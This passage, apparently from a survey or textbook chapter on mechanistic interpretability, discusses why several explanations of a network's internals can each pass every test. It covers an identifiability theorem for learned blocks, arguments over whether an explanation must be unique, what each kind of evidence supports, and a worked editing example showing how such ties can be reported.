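Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove a more general result in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* They divide the internal state into blocks of coordinates and compute one concept from each block. A change of coordinates is certain to preserve any such match between blocks and concepts exactly when it relabels the values within each block reversibly and then, at most, moves coordinates to new positions. The researcher must update the match to follow the change.

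A change that mixes blocks has no such guarantee. Suppose two binary coordinates each hold one concept, and we replace the first coordinate with a record of whether the two differed. No information is lost, but reading the first concept now requires both coordinates. Setting that concept to 0 now means copying the second coordinate into the first, instead of writing a fixed value. Some matches survive mixing by chance, so mixed blocks are a reason to test two alignments against each other but don't prove that they conflict.

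The theorem assumes that the network is deterministic, interventions replace whole blocks, the blocks are known, and the causal abstraction is exact. The first two assumptions are realistic, since a language model's internal computation is usually deterministic and DAS swaps whole subspaces. The last two are unrealistic, because finding the blocks is most of the work in practice and alignments in language models are rarely exact.

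The accompanying experiment also used very favourable conditions. Zaghw and colleagues trained small autoencoders, which compress their inputs and then reconstruct them, and matched the networks' design to how the data was made. They discarded six of the ten networks meant to receive edits because they reconstructed the data badly. In the other four, edits translated from a reference network had errors of 0.009 to 0.012, compared with 0.007 in the reference itself. So the theorem is good for recognizing surviving explanations that differ only in labelling, but there is little evidence yet about how well it applies to approximate alignments in large models.

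### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some explanations that pass every test will still differ in substance. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. People disagree about how much this matters.

The best argument for demanding a single explanation is that, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, explanations that fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data. Which one a researcher reports may depend on the dataset or the search settings. If so, anyone who uses that explanation to predict how the network will behave in new situations is relying on an accidental choice.

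Requiring a unique explanation may be unreasonable, though. Physicists have two standard formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues use them as an example of theories that coexist although evidence can't distinguish them. We know all of a network's weights, so we can calculate every number in it, but that doesn't determine which short summary of those numbers is right.

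Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the search for one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists can treat a nerve cell's firing as a simple step in one explanation and, in another, explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both explanations are true. Williams and colleagues argue that the most useful level depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

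This is convincing for explanations at different levels. "The network checks the lower bound" doesn't conflict with an account of which neurons perform the check. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately held the goal and the type of simplification fixed, so the argument doesn't resolve the conflict between the rival explanations they found.

A more radical reply is that prediction and control are enough. Wu and colleagues made a similar argument as part of their defense of DAS against the charge that it produces illusions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* develops the idea into a general framework, in which an explanation is a simpler stand-in for the network. The researcher specifies which questions the stand-in should answer, how often each will come up, what forms the stand-in may take, and how to measure its errors. If two explanations answer all of those questions equally well,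 someone with no other questions loses nothing by using either.

Others would break ties by choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, but Méloux and colleagues found that this couldn't single out one explanation even in their tiny networks. They also doubt that an explanation should be dismissed because it uses one more neuron than an entirely different one. Simplicity also depends on which operations the observer treats as basic. "Exclusive or" is a single step if it counts as basic, but several if it has to be built from "and", "or" and "not". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that the best explanation depends on its user's existing concepts, prior beliefs and purpose.

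Whether simplicity helps depends on why several explanations passed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes. Sometimes the data are too limited to choose between explanations, and it is sensible to consider only simple ones. In other cases, the network has several pathways, each of which could produce the behaviour on its own. Choosing the simplest explanation would then hide real pathways, and the remedy is to use more targeted interventions.

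Evidence from other tasks can also favour one of the explanations that passed every test. Llama-3.1-8B seems to use ordinary addition for months, weekdays and hours, so addition is a reasonable first guess for another cyclic task. That guess helps the researcher decide what to test next, but a report shouldn't present it as a finding about the new task.

The case for prediction and control seems the strongest of these, as long as the declared questions cover everything the explanation will be used for. Narrowing the candidates down to one explanation then matters whenever those that pass every test would lead someone to act in different ways.

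### What each kind of evidence supports

Explanations that pass every test often look tied because the tests they passed support only weaker claims. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the steps between observing something inside a network and claiming a mechanism.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
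| A probe can read a variable from the internal state | The information is present | Whether the network uses it |
| Changing a part changes the output | The part matters | What the part does |
| Changing the part has effects that one proposed role predicts and its rivals don't | The part plays that role | How it depends on other parts |
| Changing several parts, separately and together, has the predicted effects | How the parts are organized | Whether the organization is the same elsewhere |
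| The result repeats across inputs, training runs or models | Which level of description is stable | Conditions that nobody has tested |

Every row also depends on the method of measurement, as when zeroing connections and replacing them gave different results in the copying task.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the fourth row with an experiment on mice by Nuo Li and colleagues (2016). While a mouse waits to make a movement, both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both halves, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. So either half can hold the plan and restore it in the other. If the researchers had silenced only one half, they might have concluded that it didn't matter. Intervening on two places in a network at once follows the same reasoning.

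### Reporting the survivors

A researcher who can't reduce the list to one explanation can still report a definite result:

1. Name every survivor, after merging those that differ only in labelling.
2. State what they all agree on, including the inputs and outputs to which the agreement applies.
3. Claim only that.
4. Describe an intervention on which they predict different results, or say that none is known.

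Méloux and colleagues found that the same formula could fit perfectly at several places in one network. A made-up network shows why this matters for editing. It takes x, y and z as inputs and outputs their total, x + y + z, and the difference x + y − z. Its first layer stores a = x + y. The second layer copies a into p and computes q = a − z. The network outputs p + z as the total and q as the difference.

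Suppose two researchers have studied only the total. Both say the network computes a partial sum and then adds z, but one places the partial sum at a and the other at p. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), swapping either a or p gives a total of 9 + 3 = 12. Both explanations have an IIA of 100% on every possible pair.

Now somebody wants to edit the network so that its totals come out one higher. On the input (1, 2, 3), the two explanations recommend different edits:

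| | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 6 | 0 |
| Add 1 to a | 7 | 1 |
| Add 1 to p | 7 | 0 |

Both edits have the requested effect, but the first also changes the difference, which neither researcher had looked at. Under the rule, they would name both locations in their report. They would write that the network computes x + y before adding z, and that changing the stored value at either location changes the total by the same amount. They would not claim that either location is the only one that stores the partial sum, or that an edit there affects nothing else.

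The report would also propose intervening on a and p together and checking both answers. Setting a to 9 and resetting p to 3 returns the total to 6, so a affects the total only through p. But the difference becomes 9 − 3 = 6, so a affects the difference by another route. Editing p is therefore the way to change only the total, while editing a changes both answers together.

In a language model, any other task that might use the same variable can serve as the second answer. If two alignments place the variable for a city's country at different layers and work equally well, the researcher can make the same edit at each layer and then ask the model about the city's currency, its language and some unrelated facts. Later layers may compensate for an edit, so the researcher may want to check the result on many prompts.

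Choosing the location doesn't fully determine the edit either. Zaghw and colleagues note that many states of a block can stand for the same value of a concept, so an instruction such as "set the country to Japan" can be carried out in many ways. In their experiment, they chose the state closest to the block's current one. People who agree on the explanation and the location could still change the network differently, so the report should include the rule for choosing the new state.
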